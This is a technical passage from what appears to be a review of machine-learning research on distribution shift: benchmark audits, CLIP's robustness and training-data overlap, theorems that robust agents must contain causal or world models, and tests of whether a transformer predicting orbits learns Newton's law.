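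Salaudeen and colleagues prove that accuracy on the line disappears when their conditions hold, so a benchmark that shows the line doesn't meet those conditions. Most of the leading data sets they audited, from DomainBed and a second collection called WILDS, show the line. Coloured MNIST and Waterbirds reverse their spurious correlations by design. Waterbirds is an artificial set in which water and land backgrounds swap between the two kinds of bird. According to Stanford HAI, the researchers also found harmful correlations in CivilComments, a collection of online comments that a model must classify as toxic or not. Camelyon17 shows no clear line in Miller's plots, but that alone doesn't establish that it meets the conditions, since a line can break down for other reasons, such as chance differences between training runs. For future benchmarks, Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for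 natural interventions, such as a pandemic.

This is a good argument about what a benchmark can measure, but it doesn't show how often harmful shifts occur. Users of these models do encounter new camera locations and later satellite pictures. If classifiers keep their ranking under these changes, a developer choosing one for next year's satellite pictures can reasonably rely on ordinary accuracy. Discarding every benchmark where accuracy on the old and new test sets falls along a line would leave a set on which ordinary training does badly because of how the set was selected. A hospital that knows about the chest tubes still needs the harder test.

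### Failures hidden in an average

Even when models that score higher on the original test set also score higher on the new one, they can do worse on many of the new pictures. Suppose 70 of 100 new pictures have backgrounds like those in training and 30 have misleading ones. One classifier gets 80 per cent of the first group right and 50 per cent of the second, or 71 pictures in all. Another relies more on backgrounds and gets 95 and 30 per cent, or about 76 in all, so it scores higher overall despite doing much worse on the misleading pictures.

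In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed OODSelect to find such groups without knowing beforehand what misleads the models. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models on the same domains and recorded which examples from the new domain each model got right. They then chose a subset size, gave each example a weight between 0 and 1, and used an optimiser to adjust the weights so that the correlation between accuracy in the training domain and accuracy on the subset was as low as possible. A penalty kept the total weight close to the chosen size.

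The table gives the largest subset they found in each collection with a correlation below −0.3.

| Collection | Examples in the new domain | Size of subset | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77 |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41 |
| VLCS (everyday objects) | 2,656 | 800 | 30 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27 |
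| Terra Incognita (wildlife) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25 |
| PACS (photographs to sketches) | 3,929 | 250 | 6 |

For the X-rays, the correlation across models was 0.86 on the whole new domain and −0.60 on the subset. In Terra Incognita, it was 0.89 on all the pictures from a new camera location and −0.77 on a subset of 1,000. That subset included bobcats that were partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while the pictures left out showed bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight.

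### Could the selection create the effect?

OODSelect searches for a negative correlation, so finding one is weak evidence by itself. With thousands of examples to choose from, a search can collect pictures that a few good models happened to get wrong. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore choose the subset with one group of models and measure the correlation on others. When the two groups also had different kinds of architecture, the correlation on the X-rays was weaker but still negative, so the failures aren't peculiar to the models used in the search.

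Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation of the full set. The examples that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone doesn't produce the effect. Distance from the training data doesn't produce it either, since the correlation often stayed positive when the researchers used another network to choose the pictures least like those in training. The selected X-rays also differed medically from the rest. A category of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs made up 68 per cent of the subset and 61 per cent of the whole domain.

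These checks make a statistical accident unlikely, but wrong labels are harder to rule out. If an X-ray of a healthy chest is labelled "finding", a model that reads it correctly is marked wrong, while a worse model may be marked right. Better models would then score lower on mislabelled X-rays without relying on any shortcut. The comparison with the most misclassified examples doesn't rule this out, because nearly every model gets those examples wrong.

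The shares in the table are also easy to misread. Suppose a weaker model gets 70 of 100 X-rays right and a stronger one 77. On 23 of the X-rays, the weaker model gets 10 right and the stronger one 22. On the other 77, the weaker model gets 60 right and the stronger one 55, but the two could give the same answer on 66 of these and differ on only 11. Average accuracy on the 55,000 X-rays also falls as models improve, but many of those X-rays may not contribute to the fall.

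Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge the alternative view that a correlation which helps on the new domain as a whole shouldn't count as spurious there. A hospital that only wants the fewest errors overall could accept that view. But the researchers report that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lung lining or an enlarged central chest, which a doctor treating those patients would want to know. Their method needs labelled examples from the new domain, so it can find such failures in existing benchmarks but can't help a hospital that has no labels yet choose a model.

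### CLIP and effective robustness

In 2021, OpenAI released CLIP, an image model that scored well above the usual line. CLIP was trained to match 400 million pictures from the web with the text that accompanied them. To classify a new picture, it compares the picture with a short text naming each possible class and chooses the closest match. It can therefore be tested on ImageNet without training on ImageNet's labels.

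Researchers measure how far a model lies above the line by its effective robustness:

effective robustness = accuracy on the new test − accuracy the line predicts from the model's ImageNet score.

Recht's formula predicts that a classifier with 75 per cent on the original ImageNet test will score about 63 on the rebuilt one, a drop of 12 points. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) report that CLIP models drop by only 6 points. A CLIP model with 75 per cent on ImageNet would therefore score 69 on the rebuilt test, an effective robustness of 6 points. CLIP models also did better than their ImageNet accuracy predicts on sketches, artistic renditions, and household objects seen from odd angles. Years of work on special training methods had not produced similar gains on the rebuilt ImageNet test or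 the household objects.

Fang and colleagues tested five possible explanations: the size of the training set, the kinds of pictures in it, the use of text in training, the use of text when classifying, and CLIP's training objective. Earlier work had ruled out size, because training on a random part of the same data lowers a model's accuracy but leaves it on the line. To test the role of text, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They trained one network on the pictures with this text, as CLIP was trained, and another on the same pictures with ordinary class labels. The network trained with text was no more robust than the one trained with labels.

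Fang and colleagues also tested training without a language model, using 15 million captioned pictures from the web. They first trained a network on the pictures alone, then on class labels obtained by searching the captions for class names. The network matched a CLIP model trained on the same pictures. They conclude that the greater diversity of CLIP's training pictures accounts for almost all of its robustness. Text helps indirectly, because it lets developers use varied pictures from the web without paying people to label them.

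### What the training pictures already contained

Diverse training data could help a network by teaching it features that work under conditions it has never seen, or simply by including the conditions of the test. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, investigated this with LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web pictures used to train an open version of CLIP. They found that LAION-400M contains near-duplicates of 3.1 per cent of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, a standard test set of black-and-white sketches, while ImageNet's own training set contains near-duplicates of only 0.04 per cent. CLIP correctly classified about 69 per cent of the duplicated sketches, compared with 35 per cent of those with nothing similar in LAION-400M.

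The duplicated sketches may also have been easier, so the researchers changed the training data and trained CLIP again. For each test picture, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set, then removed every LAION picture that was more similar to the test picture than that. The retrained CLIP lost only a little accuracy on the tests the researchers had filtered for. If its success had come from having closer matches in its training data, it should have fallen to the level of ordinary ImageNet classifiers.

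Close copies of the test pictures therefore explain little of CLIP's advantage. But the filter could still leave in many drawings that were not too similar to any test picture. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization (2024)* describes a stricter experiment that excluded drawings, paintings and other renditions from training altogether. The researchers sorted LAION into about 57 million natural pictures and 16 million renditions. They trained one CLIP model on the natural pictures alone and compared it with another trained on an equally large sample of ordinary LAION data.

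CLIP did substantially worse on renditions, such as sketches, when it was trained without any, at every training set size tested. In one pair of tests, a model trained only on natural pictures got 37 per cent of natural pictures right but 22 per cent of renditions; in another pair, it got 40 and 18 per cent. When some of the natural pictures in training were replaced with renditions, accuracy on renditions depended largely on how many were included. CLIP can recognise a sketch of a dog without having seen a nearly identical one, but much of its ability to recognise sketches comes from having seen sketches.

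Whether a test is out-of-distribution depends on the training set. ImageNet-Sketch differs from ImageNet's training images but partly resembles images collected from the web. Of ImageNet's own test images, 2.67 per cent have near-duplicates in ImageNet's training set, but only 0.14 per cent have them in LAION, a dataset of web images. The ImageNet score is therefore not an in-distribution score for CLIP, which is trained on web images. For CLIP, effective robustness compares two tests that both differ from the training data, and a small drop in accuracy from ImageNet to the second test may just mean that the second is closer to that data.

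On the OODSelect subsets where ordinary classifiers showed a negative correlation, models trained on pictures and text showed positive ones, between 0.62 and 1.00. The same difficulty applies here, and Salaudeen and colleagues warn against reading this result as robustness. The models may have been trained on none of the domains or, since much of the data is public, on all of them.

Researchers can call a test out-of-distribution for a web-trained model only after searching its training data for the relevant conditions as well as for copies of the test pictures. They can search LAION, but not data that a developer keeps private. Pictures taken after training ended can't be copies, but they may show conditions that appear many times in the training data. The most reliable approach is to retrain the model without one kind of picture and then test it on that kind. If broad training data cover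 the conditions of use, a model may work well without separating causes from other clues. But CLIP's accuracy on sketches gives a hospital little reason to expect similar accuracy on scans that are unlike any images on the web.

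## The proof that adapting to every intervention requires a causal model

The tests on tables and photographs covered only a few changes for each model, such as a new group of patients or a new camera location. A model can cope with a few changes for many reasons, including luck and varied training data. Richens and Everitt, two researchers at Google DeepMind, instead considered an agent that makes good decisions after every possible change to its environment. They proved that such an agent must know, at least approximately, what causes what in that environment.

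The agent in this proof is given a description of each change and may choose a new rule in response, without any new data, whereas the predictors in Bühlmann's worst-case theorem must apply one fixed rule everywhere. In the blood-test example, an agent that knows the causal model can reverse the test's weight when told that the laboratory has reversed its scale. If told that the test has become noisier, it can work out how much less weight to give it. In both cases it still uses the blood test, which is an effect of the illness. Having a causal model is therefore different from using only causal features, the approach Nastl and Hardt tested.

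### The decision task

Richens and Everitt describe a task with three kinds of variables. Chance variables make up the environment, the decision D is the agent's choice, and the utility U is a number that scores the outcome. The agent may observe some of the chance variables, and its policy π is the rule that turns those observations into a decision. Ordinary prediction is one such task, where the decision is the predicted label and the utility is the negative of the error.

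The causal model covers the chance variables, each with finitely many values. Richens and Everitt write a variable's mechanism as P(v | pa), the probability that the variable takes the value v given the values pa of the variable's direct causes. The graph includes every common cause, whether or not the agent can observe it.

The changes are local interventions, which replace a variable's value v with f(v), where f depends on no other variable. Examples are setting X to 3, adding 2 to it, or swapping yes and no. A mixture applies one of several local interventions, each with a given probability. Adding noise to a measurement is a mixture, because it shifts the value by a random amount. Richens and Everitt also allow changes that hide some of the agent's observations.

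The proof leaves out more general changes because a list of permitted changes that included them could reveal the kind of causal fact the proof has to recover. If Y causes X, making Y depend on X would create a loop in the graph, so a list that permitted this change would reveal that Y does not cause X.

Regret, written δ, measures how well the agent copes with a change σ:

δ = expected utility of the best policy under σ − expected utility of the agent's policy under σ.

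The proof also assumes that the decision does not influence any chance variable that affects the utility, and that no single policy is best under every distribution. If one policy were, an agent could follow it everywhere and have no regret without knowing anything about causes.

### Three theorems

Theorem 1 concerns an optimal agent, meaning one with zero regret. For almost all tasks that meet the assumptions, the agent's policies under all mixtures of local interventions determine the entire graph and all the probabilities P(v | pa) for the variables that influence the utility. "Almost all" excludes exact coincidences, which have zero probability if the model's parameters are drawn at random. For example, a variable might change the spread of another variable but not its average, leaving the best decision the same. An optimal agent could then ignore the first variable.

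Theorem 2 covers agents whose regret is at most δ under every change. Their policies determine an approximate model with probabilities P′ that satisfy

|P′(v | pa) − P(v | pa)| ≤ γ(δ),

where γ(0) = 0 and γ grows in proportion to δ while δ is small. The recovered graph contains no false arrows, but it can lack arrows for weak influences.

Theorem 3 is the converse. Anyone with the true causal model can work out the best policy after any known change, including changes to how a variable depends on its causes, and for any utility that depends on the variables in the model. If the model's probabilities are wrong by at most a small amount ε, the regret is at most proportional to ε. An approximate causal model is therefore necessary and sufficient for low regret under all the changes in Theorem 2.

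### Recovering the model from a doctor's bets

The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a doctor bets on whether a typical patient on a ward has an infection (Y = 1) or not (Y = 0). She scores 1 for a correct bet and 0 for a wrong one. She sees none of the patients, but she is told that a random share q of them have taken a drug that always cures the infection, so Y is 0 for them whatever it was before.

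When q is 0 she bets that the patient is infected, and when q is 1 she bets that he isn't. Suppose she always makes the best bet and switches at q = 0.375. The two bets must be equally good there, which means that half the patients are infected:

(1 − 0.375) · P(Y = 1) = 0.5, so P(Y = 1) = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

Her bets have revealed the infection rate without the drug. We can now ask her about wards where everyone has been exposed to the pathogen, do(X = 1), and wards where nobody has, do(X = 0).

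| Ward before the drug | Bet switches at q | P(Y = 1) if she has no regret | P(Y = 1) if her regret is up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 0.375 | 0.8 | 0.72–0.88 |
| Everyone exposed | 4/9 | 0.9 | 0.81–0.99 |
| Nobody exposed | 1/6 | 0.6 | 0.54–0.66 |

Exposure changes the infection rate, so X influences Y. If the infection influenced exposure instead, forcing X to a value would leave the infection rate at 0.8, and all three switches would come at 0.375. Since the two variables have no hidden common cause in this example, the ordinary infection rate is an average of the other two:

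0.9 · P(X = 1) + 0.6 · (1 − P(X = 1)) = 0.8, so P(X = 1) = 2/3.

This completes the causal model, which has an arrow from X to Y. In the model, two-thirds of patients are exposed, and the infection rate is 90 per cent with exposure and 60 per cent without.

The general proof works backwards from the utility in the same way, one variable at a time. Suppose moving patients to single rooms affects infection only through exposure. If the doctor's bet for a ward of single rooms switches at q = 1/3, the infection rate there is 0.5/(2/3) = 0.75, or 75 per cent. This is halfway between 60 and 90 per cent, so half of these patients are exposed. We can therefore infer from her bets how rooms affect exposure, although she never bet on exposure or observed it.

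For other utilities, let Δ be the advantage of one decision over another under the change we are studying, and let Δ′ be its advantage under a second intervention that fixes all the relevant variables. We can calculate Δ′ from the known utility function. At the switch, (1 − q)·Δ + q·Δ′ = 0, so we can then calculate Δ from q. In the doctor's case, Δ′ is −1 because betting on infection always loses once everybody has been cured.

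### When the agent makes mistakes

A doctor with regret of up to 0.1 may make either bet when between 45 and 55 per cent of the patients are infected, because the two bets then differ by at most 0.1. If she switches at q = 0.375, the infection rate without the drug could be anything from 0.72 (0.45/0.625) to 0.88 (0.55/0.625). Doubling the regret would double the width of this range.

The ranges for the exposed and unexposed wards in the table don't overlap, so her bets still show that exposure matters. At a regret of 0.2 both ranges would include 0.72, and the arrow from X to Y would no longer be certain. At 0.5 her bets may reveal nothing, since she could keep regret that low by tossing a coin.

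Errors can also grow as the proof moves to variables further from the utility. With a regret of 0.1, the three switches in the table narrow the share of exposed patients only to between 18 and 100 per cent. Even a regret of 0.01, which fixes the infection rate to within about 0.008, leaves an error of about 0.05 in the share exposed. Theorem 2 guarantees that errors shrink in proportion to regret when regret is small, but an agent can satisfy the theorem while knowing the more distant causes only very roughly.

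Richens and Everitt also simulated 1,000 random environments with two binary variables that the agent couldn't observe. They set the maximum regret at 30 per cent of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions. Their procedure still found the right causal structure in about 90 per cent of the environments, whereas guessing between the two possible arrows would be right half the time. They constructed the agents by calculating the best decision and choosing at random whenever the regret limit allowed either one. The experiment therefore tests the recovery procedure and gives no evidence about what trained agents learn.

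A commentary on the online forum LessWrong, *Proof Explained for Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, argues that the proof of Theorem 2 relies on three unstated assumptions. The agent must not choose at random, its regret must be small for every possible observation, not just on average, and it must switch between decisions at simple boundaries like those of an optimal agent.

In the doctor's case, two of these can be relaxed. If she bets at random with a regret of at most 0.1, she makes the wrong bet more than half the time only when 40 to 60 per cent of patients are infected. Treating the point where her more frequent bet changes as the switch widens the range for the infection rate from 0.72–0.88 to 0.64–0.96, but her bets are still informative. If she instead switches back and forth, she does so only while 45 to 55 per cent are infected, so the original range still holds.

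The assumption about observations matters more. Suppose 5 per cent of patients have a rash. A doctor who always bets wrongly on them loses at most 0.05 on average, so she can keep her average regret within a limit of 0.1 without knowing anything about them. This problem affects only part of the proof, because Richens and Everitt hide all the agent's observations when they deal with variables that influence the utility by a route other than the agent's decision. The theorem therefore seems to need a more careful statement, but the criticism doesn't seem to overturn its main idea.

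### How much the theorem requires

An agent that adapts to only a few kinds of change need not have a causal model. If the doctor bets well for every q but doesn't know how to bet when exposure changes, we can infer from her bets that 80 per cent of patients are infected without the drug, but not whether exposure causes infection. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to a smaller set of changes must still have some causal knowledge, but they leave open how much.

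The theorem doesn't conflict with the results on the sixteen prediction tasks, where models using every column did best. Each model there had to work in just one new domain, which it could do without the information needed to handle every mixture of interventions on every relevant variable.

Another objection is that real agents are rarely told what has changed. Richens and Everitt reply that an agent that can adapt without being told could also adapt if told, since it could ignore the information. Adapting without being told therefore requires at least as much knowledge as adapting when told. This reply works for Theorem 2 but not for Theorem 3, where the causal model is useful because the agent knows which change to apply to it.

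Knowing the causes is sometimes not enough for an agent to adapt if it isn't told what has changed. Suppose one possible change infects every patient on the doctor's ward and another cures them all. If she sees no patients and is told nothing about the change, no betting strategy can guarantee a regret below 0.5, the same regret she would get by tossing a coin. The agent in the theorem may therefore not exist when changes are unannounced. Agents that do make observations face a similar difficulty, because Zuo and Wang proved that two different shifts can change the inputs in exactly the same way.

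*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) proposes a way to act when observations give some clue about which change has occurred. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a model of a series of decisions in which the agent sees only part of the environment's state. The agent assigns a probability to every combination of state and possible change, and updates these probabilities as it observes more. The paper proves that, over a limited number of steps, the value of the best plan keeps the mathematical form that standard planning methods rely on. The agent still needs a causal model and a list of the changes that might have occurred.

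Theorem 1 also implies that no learning method can guarantee low regret under every intervention if the training data fit two causal models that require different decisions after some intervention. Unlabelled inputs from the new domain can sometimes show which model is correct. For example, an intervention that makes a disease rarer will also make a symptom rarer if the disease causes the symptom, but not if the symptom causes the disease.

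### What "has learned a causal model" means

Richens and Everitt say an agent has learned a causal model if its policies contain the same information as the model, so that someone could use the policies to answer any question they could answer with the model. The doctor might remember only that she should switch at 0.375, 4/9 and 1/6. She would not know the causal graph or how many patients are exposed, but anyone who knew how her bets were scored could work out both from those three numbers.

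The theorem therefore doesn't show that an agent stores a graph or consults one when it decides. Some readers find the paper's term "world model" misleading because it suggests a separate part of the agent that represents the world. Finding such a part requires evidence from inside the agent. Richens and Everitt mention a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When researchers changed the network's internal representation of the board, its predicted moves changed to match.

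The person recovering the model also has to supply the list of variables and the utility function. One use Richens and Everitt propose is to extract an understandable causal model from an agent that controls a system people don't understand, such as a hot plasma. In that case, people may not know which variables to list.

### Decisions that affect the environment

The assumption that decisions don't influence the environment excludes many of the cases where causal knowledge seems most useful. A hospital that sends a pneumonia patient home changes his chance of survival, and a self-driving car that changes lanes affects the traffic around it. Richens and Everitt expected their theorems to extend to such cases, which they call mediated, because the assumption mainly simplified the proofs.

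Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, report a proof that agents that adapt to distribution shifts must have learned the causal model, even when their actions change the environment. The result also covers some settings with several agents, where one robust agent can be enough to recover the model and work out the best policies for the others.

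An earlier paper, Ceriscioli and Mohan's *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), gives an example in which the agent's decision influences X, and X may influence Y. In the calculation, the agent gets a point for matching Y. Setting X to 0 removes the decision's influence on Y, so the method from the doctor's case applies. Suppose an intervention sets X to 0 with probability q and otherwise sets Y to 1. If the agent switches its decision at q = 5/7, Y must be 0 half the time at that point, so P(Y = 0 | do(X = 0)) = 0.5/(5/7) = 0.7. Repeating this with X set to 1 gives P(Y = 0 | do(X = 1)) = 0.1. The two probabilities differ, so X influences Y.

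In this short version, however, the method doesn't recover the mechanisms of variables that the decision directly influences. It can't recover how the agent's choice affects X, because it sets X from outside. For a hospital, the missing part could be the effect of sending a patient home, which is what the doctors most need to know. The method also assumes that the agent is optimal and that the researcher already knows which variables the decision directly affects and what else causes them.

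### New goals in the same environment

A later theorem concerns agents that pursue many goals in an environment that stays the same. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, describe the environment by its states, the agent's possible actions, and the probability P that a given action in one state leads to another. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching one place and then another, or a choice between such sequences. The agent's chance of achieving each goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its policy then determines an estimate P̂ of each probability, with

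|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If n is 101, δ is 0.1 and the true probability is 0.2, the error is at most 0.06. If the true probability is 0.01, the error limit is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability, so the agent may have learned nothing about how likely rare events are.

The proof again uses a switch between two options. Suppose a robot can press a button that opens a door with probability 0.7. We offer it two goals for the next ten presses: the door opens at most k times, or it opens more than k times. The robot first moves left or right to commit to one of them. The second goal is more likely to succeed when k is 6 (65 per cent), and the first is more likely when k is 7 (62 per cent). The best robot therefore switches goals between k = 6 and k = 7, which shows that the door opens on about 70 per cent of presses. A longer series of presses gives a more precise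 estimate.

An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action doesn't need this knowledge, because it only has to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely that action is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can narrow down the probabilities at all from such an agent's policy, even if the agent is optimal.

In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's condition. The researchers still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. This suggests that the result doesn't require competence at every goal, at least in small environments.

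The result gives less support to the argument about causes than the paper's title might suggest. If a state includes X and Y at the same moment, you usually can't tell from the probabilities of moving between states whether X causes Y or Y causes X. An agent can plan perfectly for new goals without knowing which, as long as nobody intervenes on X or Y. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. They also state that their theorem proves a policy contains a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

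Their proof assumed an agent that sees the full state and never acts at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both restrictions, provided δ is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin between two options can achieve half the best possible success rate without knowing which is better. Cifuentes also shows that, for agents that don't act at random, choices between two sequences of sub-goals are enough to recover the probabilities, so the agent has to be good at far fewer goals.

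The extension to partly hidden environments implies that an agent must know the environment's probabilities to be optimal, even if every state looks the same to it. The goals refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve one without ever finding out that it has. After its first choice, it can act at random until the required events happen, because the theorem doesn't penalise delay. Cifuentes notes that such a penalty might make the result false. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, an agent that always observes the same thing can be optimal without knowing anything about the underlying environment.

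## A transformer that predicts orbits without Newton's law

Richens and his co-authors proved that a world model can be inferred from an agent that copes with a very wide range of changes or goals. Their theorems don't cover a network trained only to predict, so researchers have to test for a world model in other ways. Planetary orbits are a good test because physicists already know the right model. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described each planet's path as an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which is enough to predict where the planet will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity, F = G·m₁·m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. The same law also explains tides and falling stones, which Kepler's ellipses don't describe.

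Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law of gravity, which explains the orbits Kepler described. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions every week or every six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins about 2 million kilometres wide and gave every bin its own token, the unit in which a language model reads and writes. They then trained a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, with 109 million adjustable parameters to predict the next position.

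On held-out solar systems, the transformer's predictions had an R² above 0.9999. But planets move so little between observations that repeating the last position would score above 0.998, going by the paper's error figures. Forecasts 100 steps ahead are a harder test, and there the transformer's mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from repeating the last position.

The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so every planet followed an exact ellipse. A network that continues ellipses could therefore predict these data as well as one that calculates forces. D'Amour and colleagues call this kind of problem underspecification, and measuring accuracy on more orbits of the same kind can't distinguish the two networks.

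### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues designed a test of how a network generalises from a few examples of a new task. They first choose a candidate world model, a rule φ that assigns a state to every input. They then invent many small tasks whose correct answers depend only on the state. For each task, they fine-tune a fresh copy of the network by training it a little further on a few examples. Finally, they compare each copy's answers on other inputs.

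The simplest case is a piece that moves along a row of five positions, starting from position 1. The network's input is only the list of moves, each of which is right, left or stay. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2, so they lead to the same state. Each task assigns every position a random label, 0 or 1, and a copy of the network learns from 100 labelled sequences. If the network has learned to keep track of the position, it should give both sequences the same label in every task.

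Two scores measure this:

R-IB = E[ 1{m_D(X) = m_D(X′)} | φ(X) = φ(X′) ]

D-IB = 1 − E[ 1{m_D(X) = m_D(X′)} | φ(X) ≠ φ(X′) ]

Here m_D(X) is the answer for input X after fine-tuning on task D, 1{…} equals 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over tasks and pairs of inputs. R-IB, the inductive bias towards respecting state, is how often two inputs in the same state get the same answer. D-IB, the inductive bias towards distinguishing state, is how often two inputs in different states get different answers. Both scores are necessary because a network that always answers 0 has a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of zero. With random labels, even a perfect network gives two different states the same answer half the time, so Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores to make 1 perfect and 0 uninformative.

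For orbits, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which vary continuously. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer on 100 tasks, each of which was to predict a different weighted sum of these quantities. They compared the results with those of an oracle, a simple model given the true state as input. The transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

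This version of the test depends partly on how the state is represented. For a given star, an ellipse and a place on it contain the same information as a position and a velocity, but a simple function of velocity can be a complicated function of the ellipse. A network that had learned Kepler's description perfectly might therefore do badly on the test.

### Five laws of gravity

Vafa and colleagues also tested how well the network predicted forces. They fine-tuned it on the eight planets of our solar system, giving it the correct force vector at 1 per cent of the points, and it predicted the remaining vectors poorly. They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems with one planet each. They summarised its predictions using symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits the data.

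They ran the search on five samples of predictions and got five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), in which the force doesn't depend on distance. This time, the oracle predicted each force from the two training cases with the most similar true states. The same search recovered Newton's law from all five samples of the oracle's predictions.

According to Vafa and colleagues, the transformer extrapolates as if it had a different law for each sample. The formulas are convincing evidence that its predictions didn't follow Newton's law, but weaker evidence that they followed five other laws. A search of this kind always returns some formula, even when the errors have no pattern, and the sines and cosines come from the short list of operations the program could use.

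The oracle also had an advantage because it received the masses directly, whereas a planet's path around a much heavier star reveals almost nothing about the planet's mass. The researchers reduced this advantage by including two correct forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data, so the network only had to learn how the force in that system changes with distance. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the motion reveals both masses. The search then gave F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which correctly weakens with distance, but at the wrong rate.

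### Boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues used two problems with a finite number of states, the row of positions and the board game Othello. In Othello, the state is the content of all 64 squares, and the network's input is again only the moves. They pre-trained five kinds of network to predict the next move, and in both problems at least 99 per cent of the networks' top predictions were legal. The table compares some of these networks with a transformer that learned the small tasks from random starting values, without pre-training.

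| Network | R-IB, row of five | D-IB, row of five | R-IB, Othello | D-IB, Othello |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no pre-training | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM (an older recurrent network) | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2 (a newer alternative to the transformer) | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

On the row, the scores were high with only two positions and fell as the researchers added more. In Othello, pre-training the transformer to predict moves left its R-IB almost unchanged but lowered its D-IB from 0.84 to 0.62, meaning it became more likely to treat two different boards as the same.

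The transformer most often failed to tell different boards apart when they had the same legal next moves. Its D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs whose legal moves differed. All five kinds of network showed such a gap in both problems. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reconstruct whole boards, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. This fits the training, which rewarded only correct next moves. On the row, positions 2, 3 and 4 all allow the same three moves, so a network needs to tell them apart only to work out when the piece will reach an end.

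### Probe scores and new tasks

If the probe measures something useful, networks with better scores should learn new tasks better. Vafa and colleagues tested this with three tasks about an Othello board: judging which colour has more pieces, whether black has more in the top half or the bottom half, and whether black has more along the edges. They combined the two scores into one, R-IB/(1 − D-IB), and compared it with performance on each task. They report correlations between 0.46 and 0.97 and conclude that networks with better scores transfer better.

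The paper gives the size of these correlations but not their sign, and its own figures show the opposite relationship. Calculated from the published scores of all ten networks, the correlations with accuracy are −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96, so networks with higher combined scores tended to be less accurate. One network without pre-training strongly influences these results. It gave almost unrelated answers to different boards, so its D-IB was 0.99 and its combined score was five times higher than any other network's. R-IB alone rises with accuracy, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.77.

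Pre-training raised the transformer's accuracy on the first question from 75 to 96 per cent, although it improved neither of the transformer's Othello scores on the probe. A network can therefore lack the bias the probe tests for and still have learned much that helps it answer new questions about the board.

Gupta and Leslie (2025) provide better evidence that a good world model helps later learning in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*. They trained transformers on Rubik's Cubes and measured how accurately a probe could read the cube's state from inside each network. With a fixed amount of fine-tuning, this accuracy strongly predicted how much the network gained from later reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards for success.

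### Three design choices

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the transformer's failure to learn Newton's law of gravity to how Vafa and colleagues set up the problem. Liu and colleagues mainly use linear probes, which fit a weighted sum of a network's internal activations to a quantity such as a planet's x coordinate. An R² close to 1 means the quantity can easily be read from the activations.

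The 7,000 bins don't encode which positions are close together. Each bin starts with its own random vector, so at first bin 3,500 is no more similar to bin 3,501 than to bin 12, and the network has to learn the layout of space from data. In the network that Vafa and colleagues trained, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from these vectors with an R² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit mapped back into space became four fuzzy clouds.

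In experiments with simple waves, Liu and colleagues found that

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15,

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. They call the poor map a "deal breaker" for learning the law of gravity. That may be too strong, since the original network still predicted positions very accurately, so its later layers must have made up for much of the distortion.

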